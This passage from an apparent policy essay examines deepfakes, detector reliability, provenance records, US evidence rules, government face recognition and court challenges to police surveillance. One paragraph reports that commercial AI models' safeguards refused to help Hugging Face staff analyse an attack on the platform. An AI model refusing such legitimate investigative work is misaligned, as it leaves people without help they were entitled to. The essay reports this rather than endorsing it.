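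Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians benefited from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the lie were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

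But an apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so it may have lowered the scores by itself. The study's own analysis suggests this, since only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference came from participants' belief that the video was fake. A comparison with politicians who said nothing, as in the American experiments, would have separated the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. Most participants were also students, and they were judging foreign politicians they had probably never heard of.

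Together, the two studies suggest that a false denial can be effective against video, though probably less so than against text. Both tested a single clip of an embarrassing moment. An agency that denied a killing filmed from six positions would find it harder to be believed, but its audience would also have strong feelings about the police.

### What detectors can do

Developers train deepfake detectors on recordings labelled as real or fake, and the detectors learn the traces that generators leave, such as unusual noise or a faint boundary around a swapped face. They tend to do well on new examples from the same generators. They do much worse on material from the internet, where the generator may be unfamiliar and repeated compression has removed many of the traces.

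*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024, in 52 languages. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images, which would leave a nearly perfect detector little better than guessing.

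Commercial detectors did better. The best one classified about 78% of the videos correctly, though it was still less accurate than human forensic analysts. That may be good enough to decide which clips an analyst should examine first, but treating the result as a verdict is dangerous. Suppose a detector is right about 78% of genuine clips and its errors are independent. If a newsroom ran it on six genuine videos of one shooting, there would be a 77% chance (1 − 0.78⁶) that it would call at least one of them fake, which is all an official would need to discredit the footage.

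A single accuracy figure also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) points out that their consequences can differ. A newsroom that publishes a fake can correct it, but a genuine video that a detector labels as fake may never reach an investigator.

Detectors have improved since 2024, but so have generators. In January 2026 Farid, who co-founded a detection company, advised the public against using apps to decide whether something is real, because the apps are unreliable. In October 2026 OpenAI warned that American courts might have no reliable way to spot deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

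Human specialists can do more, but poor recordings limit them too. WITNESS, a human rights organisation founded after the Rodney King video, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that sends disputed recordings from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. Its director, Sam Gregory, described three early cases in a 2023 talk, all audio clips that somebody had called fake. The experts concluded that a clip from Sudan was almost certainly authentic and that one from India was at least partly real, despite a politician's denial. They could not reach a conclusion about a clip from West Africa because it had background noise and Twitter had compressed it.

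So people were already dismissing at least some genuine speech as fake before video generators became common. Experts can also test a politician's voice more easily than that of a police officer shouting in the street, because they can compare the politician's voice with hours of public speeches. They usually have no similar recordings of the officer.

### Recording where a file came from

Another approach is to prove at the time of recording that a file is genuine, instead of looking for signs of forgery later. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

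When the user takes a picture, the camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel changes. It then signs the hash, along with details such as the time, using a secret key stored in the device:

signature = Sign(secret key, hash of the picture and its details)

Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this device signed this exact file. If someone crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds an entry describing the change, links it to the earlier record and signs the new version. A court could then see that a lawyer had shortened a clip without altering the remaining frames.

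The signature does not prove that the scene was real, because someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake. The cameras can also have flaws. Nikon revoked its signing certificates in September 2025 after a photographer found that one of its models could put a valid signature on a picture from another camera.

A more common problem is that the record gets lost. Social networks and messaging apps usually compress uploaded videos, which changes the hash, and many delete the attached data. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. An invisible watermark can help software find the original record in a database, but only if the camera or editing program added the watermark and somebody maintains the database. A bystander who keeps the original file on the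 phone can prove its origin even after the copies have lost their records.

A surviving record is dangerous for some witnesses because it may include the exact place and time, the model of phone and sometimes a name. An undocumented immigrant who films a raid has good reason to remove all of this before posting. The standard does not require a name, and Google's Pixel 10 signs each picture with a different key so that nobody can use the signatures to link two pictures to the same phone. But if editors and judges come to expect a record, they may distrust footage from people who have old phones or who removed the data to protect themselves.

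A trusted organisation can hold the record instead. The International Bar Association's eyeWitness to Atrocities app stores the time, place and hash of each recording and sends a copy to a secure server. Pictures taken with the app helped convict two militia commanders in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The person filming can stay anonymous, but this protects them only if the organisation can keep its files from the government it is gathering evidence against.

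### Several cameras on one event

Bystanders without special software can still produce strong evidence if more than one of them is filming. Two genuine videos of the same event must be consistent about where everyone stood, how the shadows fell and when each person moved. The sound must be consistent too, including the slight delay before a gunshot reaches a more distant phone.

A forger therefore has to get every clip right and make it consistent with all the others. The six bystander videos in The New York Times' reconstruction of Pretti's shooting form 15 pairs. If a forger had a 90% chance of making any one pair agree, and the pairs were independent, the chance of making all 15 agree would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The pairs are not actually independent, since one good three-dimensional model of the scene could produce many consistent views. Even with such a model, the forger would have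 to match the real street and get the videos posted through several unconnected people before genuine footage appeared.

The number of people who filmed an event matters more than the number of copies, because reposting a clip adds no evidence. Investigators therefore need to trace each video to the person who filmed it, and preferably speak to them. Security camera footage, a recorded emergency call or a hospital record can also corroborate a video. Corroboration is much weaker for abuses that only one person sees, such as a threat inside a home, so the witness has more need of a provenance record.

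### How American courts admit video

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a video in a US federal court must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what that side claims. The person who filmed it can usually meet this low standard by testifying that it shows what happened. The other side can still argue that the video is fake, and the jury decides whom to believe.

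Juries may not be good at spotting deepfakes. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a paper which points out that the system for authenticating evidence depends on an unstated assumption that judges and juries can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least know when they cannot.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in a California state court, the plaintiffs submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was flat, her mouth did not match her words and her expressions repeated. The judge concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case as punishment. Her ruling shows that courts will punish a forgery they detect, but because this fake was crude, the case is weak evidence of how many they miss.

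Fabricated evidence can also fool prosecutors, and the person harmed may be an innocent defendant. In a federal case in Texas, a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get a person indicted. The government later dropped the charges, and the court convicted the informant of obstructing justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that nobody has established whether the informant used AI, and that the public record does not suggest a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

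The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted Rule 901(c) to address deepfakes. Under the draft, a judge looks into a claim that a recording is an AI fake only if the party making the claim offers enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side that wants to use the recording must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

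The committee has not proposed this rule for adoption. In May 2026 it decided to keep the draft ready in case courts need it, since judges have seen few disputes over alleged deepfakes. In a survey of 931 federal judges, only 15 (1.6%) had dealt with one, but the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. Most judges already reject an objection that consists only of the word "deepfake", according to the court-reporting company Esquire Solutions' summary of the survey, *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

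Proposed Rule 707, by contrast, covers evidence that everyone knows is AI output. It would apply when a party offers a result that would normally need an expert, such as a face recognition match, through a witness who only ran the software. The party would have to show that the system is reliable, usually by calling an expert. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025, then rewrote it in May 2026 and sent it for further study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. By November, officials were close to shelving the judiciary's AI rules altogether, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

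Rule 707 would make it harder to convict someone with an unexplained face match. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether independent evaluators have access to the system, which might encourage companies to allow outside tests. The same rule would apply to civil society, so a lawyer who used face recognition to identify an officer, or a detector's score to show that a video was genuine, would probably have to pay an expert too.

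### Whether stricter rules would favour the police

Rule 901(c) would treat bystanders and police forces alike on paper, but they usually have very different evidence about their recordings.

| What a judge might ask for | Police body-camera video | Bystander video |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | Normally in the force's evidence system | On a phone that the owner may have lost or replaced, or that officers may have seized |
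| A history of who handled it | A log that the system creates automatically | Usually none |
| A witness to vouch for it | The officer or a records manager, as part of their job | The person who filmed, who may be anonymous or afraid |
| Expert analysis | Staff or a supplier | An expert whom the bystander's side must find and pay |

The draft's first step would protect bystanders, because an agency could not force them to prove a video genuine just by raising doubt. How much it protects them depends on what judges accept as evidence of fabrication. If judges accept a detector's score, an agency could run several detectors and present only a score that indicates the video is fake.

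The second step would be harder for bystanders. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says in its draft note that once there is real evidence of fabrication, the word of a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough, because an honest witness may be mistaken about whether a recording is genuine. That reasoning makes sense for someone who received a video from a friend, but much less for someone who filmed it. A judge who applied the note equally to both would discard the main evidence that most bystanders have.

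Even an unsuccessful challenge to a video burdens the party relying on it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, observes that a claim of fabrication can have procedural value without persuading the judges. A family suing a police force may have to pay for an expert and wait months for a hearing, whereas a city can spread such burdens over many cases.

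The low standard also lets in fabricated evidence against defendants. Under the draft, a defendant with evidence that police footage was fake could make the force prove it was real. Courts have rejected such claims when nothing supports them. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes one such case, *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which a Canadian judge accepted that deepfakes exist but dismissed claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

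Judges have also protected people who sue officials. The committee's note cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Judges can do this under existing rules, so bystanders do not need Rule 901(c) for protection against baseless accusations.

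If the committee revives the draft, it could reduce the imbalance by stating that matching footage from other people, or testimony from the person who filmed, can be enough to prove a video is authentic. Judges could also consider whether the party alleging a fake has its own recording of the event. For example, a police force that calls a bystander's video fabricated could settle the question by releasing the body-camera footage it is withholding.

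## Who has more computing power, data and legal authority

Governments have more computers than campaign groups, can search far more personal data, and can force people to hand over information. A police force that withholds its own footage also has an advantage over bystanders that forensic tests can't remove. AI has made computing much cheaper for outsiders, but it has done less to give them data and gives them no legal power.

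### The cost of searching footage

Suppose a legal charity has 10,000 hours of video and wants to find every scene in which an officer draws a weapon. A vision model, which answers questions about pictures, can do the first search. One frame every ten seconds makes 3.6 million frames. The model converts each frame into tokens, the small units of data by which providers usually charge. At 300 tokens a frame and an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens:

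3.6 million frames × 300 tokens = 1.08 billion tokens

1,080 million tokens × $0.20 per million = $216

Prices vary by model, and sharper pictures use more tokens, but even at ten times the price the search would cost only $2,160. Paying people to check the results costs more. The table assumes that the model writes 20 tokens per frame at $1 per million tokens and flags 1% of frames, and that a reviewer paid $25 an hour spends ten seconds on each flagged frame.

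| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the frames | 1.08 billion tokens | $216 |
| Model writes its answers | 72 million tokens | $72 |
| People check the flagged frames | 100 hours | $2,500 |
| For comparison, people watch everything once | 10,000 hours | $250,000 |

The charity would spend about $2,800 instead of $250,000. If the model flagged 10% of frames, checking them would cost $25,000, so a model with fewer false alarms may be worth a much higher price.

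The search would also miss brief events. A two-second event has only a 20% chance of appearing in a frame taken every ten seconds. When Border Patrol officers killed Alex Pretti, an agent removed Pretti's gun less than a second before the first shot. A first search of sampled frames can find the clips that show an arrest, but people still have to go through those clips closely.

A government can use the same models on live cameras. A network of 8,000 cameras, the size of Serbia's, records 192,000 hours a day. At the same sampling rate and price, reading the frames would cost about $4,100 a day, or $1.5 million a year. Few campaign groups could afford that, but a national police force could. It would probably use cheaper software built only to find faces and number plates. Staffing would be a bigger problem than money, because checking 1% of the frames would take 240 people working eight hours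 every day.

Governments can also pay for analysts. ICE plans to spend more than $100 million on a network of analysts who link its field offices to the national centres that handle identity queries, according to Kimery's *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* (2026).

Cheaper computing helps governments watch people continuously, but it also lets a small organisation search an archive of footage that its staff could never have watched in full. Investigations of abuse usually start after the event and with a limited amount of footage, so they need less computing power than continuous surveillance. AI therefore narrows the gap in computing power more than the gaps in data and legal authority.

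AI can also help outsiders work faster than censors. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor uses AI to scan Chinese social media and document protests before the authorities take the posts down, according to the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter *AI for Individual Rights*. The monitor is the only public database that tracks protests across China.

Groups with sensitive footage, such as video of witnesses, may prefer an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They can run it on their own machines, so no company receives the footage. HRF points to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which at its release performed nearly as well as the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a group needs enough hardware to run it. Chinese companies must also follow censorship rules, and running the model privately does not remove any censorship it learned in training.

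### What the US government can search

One evening in late January 2026, a Minneapolis woman named Emily was following an ICE vehicle when someone leaned out and photographed her and her car. The vehicle then pulled up beside her, and a masked agent called her by name, looked at a phone and read out her home address. Emily did not know whether the agents had searched for her face or her number plate. NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* draws on dozens of accounts of encounters with immigration officers, including Emily's, and many of them are similar.

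According to 404 Media, the Mobile Fortify app searches 200 million images by linking databases from the State Department, the border agency CBP, the FBI and state governments, and ICE could later add commercial databases. Biometric Update reports that the photographs come from sources including passports, visas and criminal records. Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by the time Illinois and Chicago sued over it, according to a complaint that Biometric Update describes. That figure does not show how many different people they scanned or how many results were correct.

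Local police may now have similar technology. In June 2026, 404 Media published a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) document about a second app, the ICE Task Force Module, which compares a face with more than 250 million government records. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE planned to offer the app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. According to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), the document gives a launch date of September 2025, so some officers may have been using the app for nine months before the public heard of it.

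After a scan, the app shows the officer either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person, or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. About 1,300 agencies take part in the programme that lets local officers make immigration arrests during ordinary police work. If each agency scanned one face a day, they would make about 475,000 scans a year. The government would keep every picture for 15 years, and, according to the document, some would be of US citizens.

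Immigration agencies also buy data. According to records obtained by 404 Media and cited in Reason's *Facial Recognition*, ICE has signed contracts worth at least $3.6 million with Clearview AI, whose software searches faces gathered from the internet. CBP has its own Clearview contract. In May 2025 ICE spent $5 million on licence-plate data from Thomson Reuters. When a state cuts off ICE's access to its driver records, as Minnesota has, the agency can often buy similar information from a broker.

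Other data comes from public services. ICE receives the names, birth dates and addresses of immigrants without legal status from the records of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. ELITE, an app made by the software company Palantir, combines addresses from Medicaid and other sources. An ICE agent testified that it works somewhat like Google Maps, showing where people who may be deportable are likely to live. ICE also sends private contractors up to 50,000 names a month each, and the contractors use databases and AI to find these people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets*.

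The main danger comes from linking these sources, so that a license plate leads to a name and then an address, and a photograph leads to a history of border crossings. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE is building a common data layer to connect systems across its divisions and had 12 AI applications in use by October 2026. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from a lawsuit by observers in Maine, which show that ICE's records on a person can also feed CBP's checks at the border.

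In June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that the department had used face recognition on protesters and had identified people at a protest in New Jersey who had also attended protests in Oregon. The administration denies having a database of protesters, but an agency that can identify people this way does not need a separate one, because it can search for each face in records it already holds.

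### What outsiders can obtain

| Subject | What immigration agencies can search | What outsiders can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Passport, visa, border and criminal-record photographs, and Clearview | Their own footage, published photographs and public face search engines |
| Vehicles | State registration records and commercial plate data | Maps of cameras, and search logs that an agency releases |
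| Home addresses | Medicaid records, registration records and data brokers | Data brokers |
| Errors in the face apps | Records of every scan | Leaks, testimony and court documents |

Privacy law accounts for part of the gap. For example, US law bars most private parties from accessing driver's licence photographs but allows law enforcement to use them. Giving campaign groups the same access would be a poor remedy, since it would expose everyone in the files to more searches. Outsiders who want accountability mostly need information about the agency's conduct, which is in the last row of the table.

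In the United States, civil society groups can request surveillance records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency normally has 20 working days to respond, but it can extend the deadline and often misses it. It can also refuse under several exemptions, including one for law enforcement techniques whose disclosure could help people break the law. An agency might use this exemption to withhold the match threshold of its face recognition software, on the grounds that people could learn how to avoid a match. Agencies often use another exemption, for personal privacy, to remove officers' names.

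A third exemption protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so a supplier's accuracy tests may stay secret even though the agency relied on them. The US Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It dropped the test that courts had generally applied, which was whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Commercial information can now count as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and the government has assured the company that it will too.

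Since 2016, agencies have been able to use most of these exemptions only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would cause harm. A requester who doubts this can sue. The agency then usually has to list what it has withheld and explain why, and the judge can read the documents in private. A lawsuit can work, but it takes a lawyer and often years, and the agency may replace the software in that time. AI can help draft requests and read thousands of released pages, but it can't recover the words under a redaction. A model asked to fill them in will guess, as it does with a masked face.

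Public records requests still produce important evidence, because agencies have to keep records for their own purposes. 404 Media reported on the local police app mainly through such requests, and obtained an internal form used to decide whether a tool needs a fuller privacy review. DHS also publishes an inventory of its AI systems, which showed that the Japanese company NEC supplied Mobile Fortify's face matching. The supplier had been unclear since the first reports about the app. According to MeriTalk, the inventory also showed that DHS had not finished its impact assessment of the app or developed a suitable fail-safe, although agents had been using it since May 2025.

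Contractors' work is harder to examine. The American Immigration Council analysed ICE's contracts for finding people and said the government had not disclosed which databases the companies use, how they check accuracy or how anyone could correct a mistake. The companies earn bonuses for confirming a person's location within one or two weeks, which creates a risk of errors.

### Powers to compel and punish

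A government's legal powers also let it act when its technology fails. Lawyers told NPR that agents had scanned clients with Mobile Fortify and taken them into custody even though the app failed to identify them. Activists depend more on the technology, because they have no name to publish if a face search fails.

Some federal agencies can also demand information from companies through administrative subpoenas, which are written demands they can issue without asking a judge or grand jury. Sherman Austin, who runs an Instagram account that reports on ICE, used public information, including a name tag visible in a photograph, to post about an agent in California. Days later, in September 2025, Meta told him that the government wanted his account data and that the company might have to respond in less than ten days. The department's stated reason was "Officer Safety/Doxing".

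Austin and an anonymous user who had collaborated on the post asked a court to block the subpoenas, and the department withdrew both. Steve Loney, an ACLU lawyer in Pennsylvania, said this had happened in every challenge he knew of. So the subpoena power is weaker than it looks once someone has a lawyer. But when a subpoena is withdrawn, a judge generally has nothing left to rule on, and a user who doesn't see the company's email in time may lose their anonymity before they can object.

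Outsiders can only request information, sue and publish. Suing gives them the closest thing to the state's power to compel, because a court can order officials to produce documents and answer questions under oath. Much of what the public knows about ELITE comes from an ICE agent's testimony in a farmworker's case in Oregon. Lawsuits can therefore get outsiders data that better software cannot, although officials can resist lawsuits too, as the dispute over evidence from the Minneapolis shootings shows.

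Court rulings on government databases have been mixed. In early 2026 a federal judge found that the US tax agency had broken tax law by giving ICE address information for more than 42,000 people. In September the US Supreme Court let DHS bring back an upgraded database for checking citizenship, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*. In India, activists have asked the Delhi High Court and India's Supreme Court to declare police use of face recognition at mass youth protests unconstitutional and order the data destroyed. Such an order would limit the police more than any tool the protesters could build, but it depends on judges being willing to issue it.

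### Dependence on private suppliers

Governments depend on private companies for much of this technology. DHS says ICE does not own the models behind Mobile Fortify or interact with them directly. CBP buys the technology from NEC and runs the models, and ICE agents see only the results. A supplier could in principle refuse to sell, or set conditions on how customers use the product.

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted permission for every lawful use. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other contractors. Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own agreement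 with the department within hours of Trump's order, and later added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans.

The difference between "lawful use" and a ban on mass surveillance matters because the US government can lawfully buy a great deal of personal data without a warrant. It could use a model to combine purchased records of people's movements and web browsing into detailed profiles without breaking any law. Anthropic's refusal showed that a supplier can object to this, but that objecting can be expensive. A contract term is weaker protection than a statute because the company can drop it, the government can choose another supplier, and the public usually can't enforce it. Anthropic's terms also would not affect face matching by NEC.

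Civil society also depends on suppliers. Phone apps need an app store, and AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reports that Apple removed the ICE-monitoring app Eyes Up under government pressure that a judge found probably unconstitutional. AI providers can also block legitimate investigations by accident. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests, so the staff used an open-weight model instead.

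A group examining violent footage or police spyware might have the same problem. It could use open-weight models instead, though governments could restrict them. More than 130 technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter in 2026 urging the US government not to restrict these models.

### Evidence from China

Most of the evidence so far concerns what governments can do with AI surveillance. Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether the technology strengthens governments in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles. They compared these reports with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were between public security bodies and face recognition companies.

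Local police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it.

It is harder to find out whether the technology then reduced protest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. The researchers used the weather to get round this. A statistical method chose the weather conditions that best predicted unrest, taking account of whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. The researchers then asked whether the same favourable weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more AI. In simplified form, their main estimate is:

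effect of protest-friendly weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI stock

The weather effect is 0.92 in a place with an average AI stock and 0.69 in a place one standard deviation above average, a fall of a quarter. The fall was more than half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run local governments.

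The size of the effect is uncertain, as the standard error of the main estimate makes any reduction from almost nothing to about half plausible. Police could not control the weather, but they chose how much AI to buy, and they may have adopted other forms of repression that the researchers did not measure. News reports also miss some protests. Beraja and colleagues argue that censorship is unlikely to explain the pattern, because they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

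The study provides little evidence about countries where courts and newspapers can challenge the police. But it is direct evidence that face recognition can reduce protest, one of the main ways people put pressure on officials. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people afterwards, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs, so the technology may ease the staff shortage that limits surveillance.

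Government spending also strengthened the suppliers. Two years after winning a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Civil society has no comparable budget to steer what the industry builds.

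### How much data outsiders need

These comparisons may exaggerate civil society's disadvantage, because officials are few and many people watch them. The government needs photographs of about 340 million people to identify anyone in the United States, while outsiders would need photographs of about 22,000 people to identify any ICE agent. Searching fewer photographs also produces fewer false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search of 200 million images would produce about 200 false matches, while a search of 22,000 would produce one only about once in 45 searches.

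The argument is right about quantity, and it explains why a small organisation can investigate a large agency. But quantity doesn't help if the agency holds the few records that matter. No outsider has a complete set of agents' photographs, and a thousand more hours of street video would not supply one. Watching in large numbers also puts the watchers at risk when the state can identify them. Emily was so shaken by her encounter that she waited for hours in a restaurant before going home. More than 30 people have given sworn statements about encounters like hers in an ACLU lawsuit in Minnesota.

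Outsiders would need even less data to test the app. If they checked a random sample of 1,000 scans and found that 50 had returned the wrong person, they could be 95% confident that the error rate for all scans was between about 4% and 6%. That sample is 1% of the first 100,000 scans. They could analyze it in a spreadsheet without AI, but someone independent would have to choose the scans, because the agency could leave out its mistakes.

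An inspector general, who audits a federal department from within, has the access to draw such a sample. In February 2026 the DHS Office of Inspector General announced an audit of how the department collects, shares and secures biometric data, and whether it does so legally. The audit's stated objective does not include measuring how often the app misidentifies people.

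## How evidence leads to sanctions, and how states push back

An inspector general can recommend changes, but a court can order an agency to stop using a system. Courts have limited police use of face recognition in Wales and Buenos Aires, while judges in London declined to do so in 2026. In these cases, the legal question and access to official records mattered more than how much evidence outsiders had gathered on their own.

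### The Cardiff case

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, while he was Christmas shopping in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The force had kept no data that could confirm this, but it did not contest his right to sue. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty and lost in the High Court in 2019. In August 2020, he won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

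The first ground was that the force's rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law", which means that published rules must limit what officials can choose to do. The second ground was that the force's data protection assessment was deficient because it assumed that the scanning did not breach Article 8.

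The third ground was equality. British public bodies must consider whether their policies could disadvantage people because of their race or sex, and the force had never checked whether its software made more mistakes with some groups. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, could not say whether it did, because the manufacturer kept its training data confidential. The judges did not find that the software was biased, but they held that the force itself had a duty to check, and that a supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse it.

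Bridges therefore won without measuring an error rate or using AI. He needed the force's documents and an expert who could explain what the police had failed to find out. An outsider without access to a system may do better with this kind of claim than by trying to prove bias.

The court declared the use unlawful but imposed no fine, and it rejected the argument that the scanning had been disproportionate. South Wales Police stopped its live deployments, wrote tighter rules, and joined the Metropolitan Police in commissioning the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. In 2023 it announced that it would resume live deployments. Because of the ruling, the public got a bias test that the force had not carried out in three years of scanning. The ruling also showed other forces what a lawful policy would have to contain.

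### The fugitive search in Buenos Aires

In April 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began comparing faces on its streets and in its underground stations with a national list of about 40,000 fugitives. A few months later police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a robbery in another city, because someone had entered his identity number instead of that of another man with the same name. The software may well have recognised him correctly, so testing its accuracy would not have caught the mistake.

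The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, a group of digital rights lawyers, sued the city, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. In 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered an inspection of the system and its records. The inspection showed that the city had sent the national identity registry nearly ten million requests for biometric data, or about 250 for every name on the fugitive list. The requests covered the country's president and vice-president, other politicians, journalists and human rights campaigners. Inspectors also found more than 15,000 people in the system who were not on the list, and signs that someone had deleted records by hand.

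The city said the requests had other purposes, and a request for someone's data does not prove that the system searched for that person. But the numbers were hard to reconcile with a system that was supposed to search only for fugitives. Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022. That September, another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had introduced it unconstitutionally because the oversight bodies required by city law were not working. An appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2023 and added that the city must first investigate whether the software treated groups differently.

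These were conditions for a restart, and the courts did not ban the technology. The city had switched off the cameras' face search in March 2020, when people began wearing masks during the pandemic, and it was still off when the appeal court ruled. The city government has since pushed to bring it back.

The lawyers got the question before a judge who was willing to open the records. Volunteers could have mapped every camera in the city without learning about the ten million requests, and no AI tool would have helped them until somebody obtained the logs.

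### The London challenge

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's September 2024 policy on facial recognition, and two judges dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026.

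The claimants argued, as Bridges had, that the policy left officers too much discretion. But the Metropolitan Police had written the policy after *Bridges* and limited that discretion. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows live face recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in security operations, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires an assessment of each deployment, including its effect on protest. The judges found this "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch.

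Carlo had attended many deployments, but the judges excluded much of her evidence or gave it no weight because they considered it an advocate's opinion. They also refused to admit Professor Utley's expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how effective the cameras were, because they said neither question helped decide whether the policy was clear enough to count as law. They would have had the same objection to better data, whether or not it was produced with AI.

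The claimants had chosen that question, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. The judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks*, also stress how little the judges were asked to decide. The ruling does not establish that the software is fair, and a future equality claim could use evidence that this case could not, such as the high share of Black people among the force's false alerts.

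Big Brother Watch is raising money for an appeal. The Record reports that the police present the judgment as a victory for public safety and say live face recognition has led to charges or cautions for 1,400 people.

### Who holds the evidence in Minnesota

Prosecutors considering charges over the deaths of Renee Good and Alex Pretti had plenty of video but lacked the evidence that federal agencies held. On 7 January 2026, the day Good died, Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension and the FBI agreed to investigate her death together. State investigators were waiting to sit in on interviews with the officers when they learned that the federal government had changed its mind. After Pretti's death on 24 January, federal agents physically kept state investigators from the scene. This account comes from a timeline in *Hennepin County Attorney’s Office, State of Minnesota, Bureau of Criminal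 Apprehension sue* (2026), by the Hennepin County Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor.

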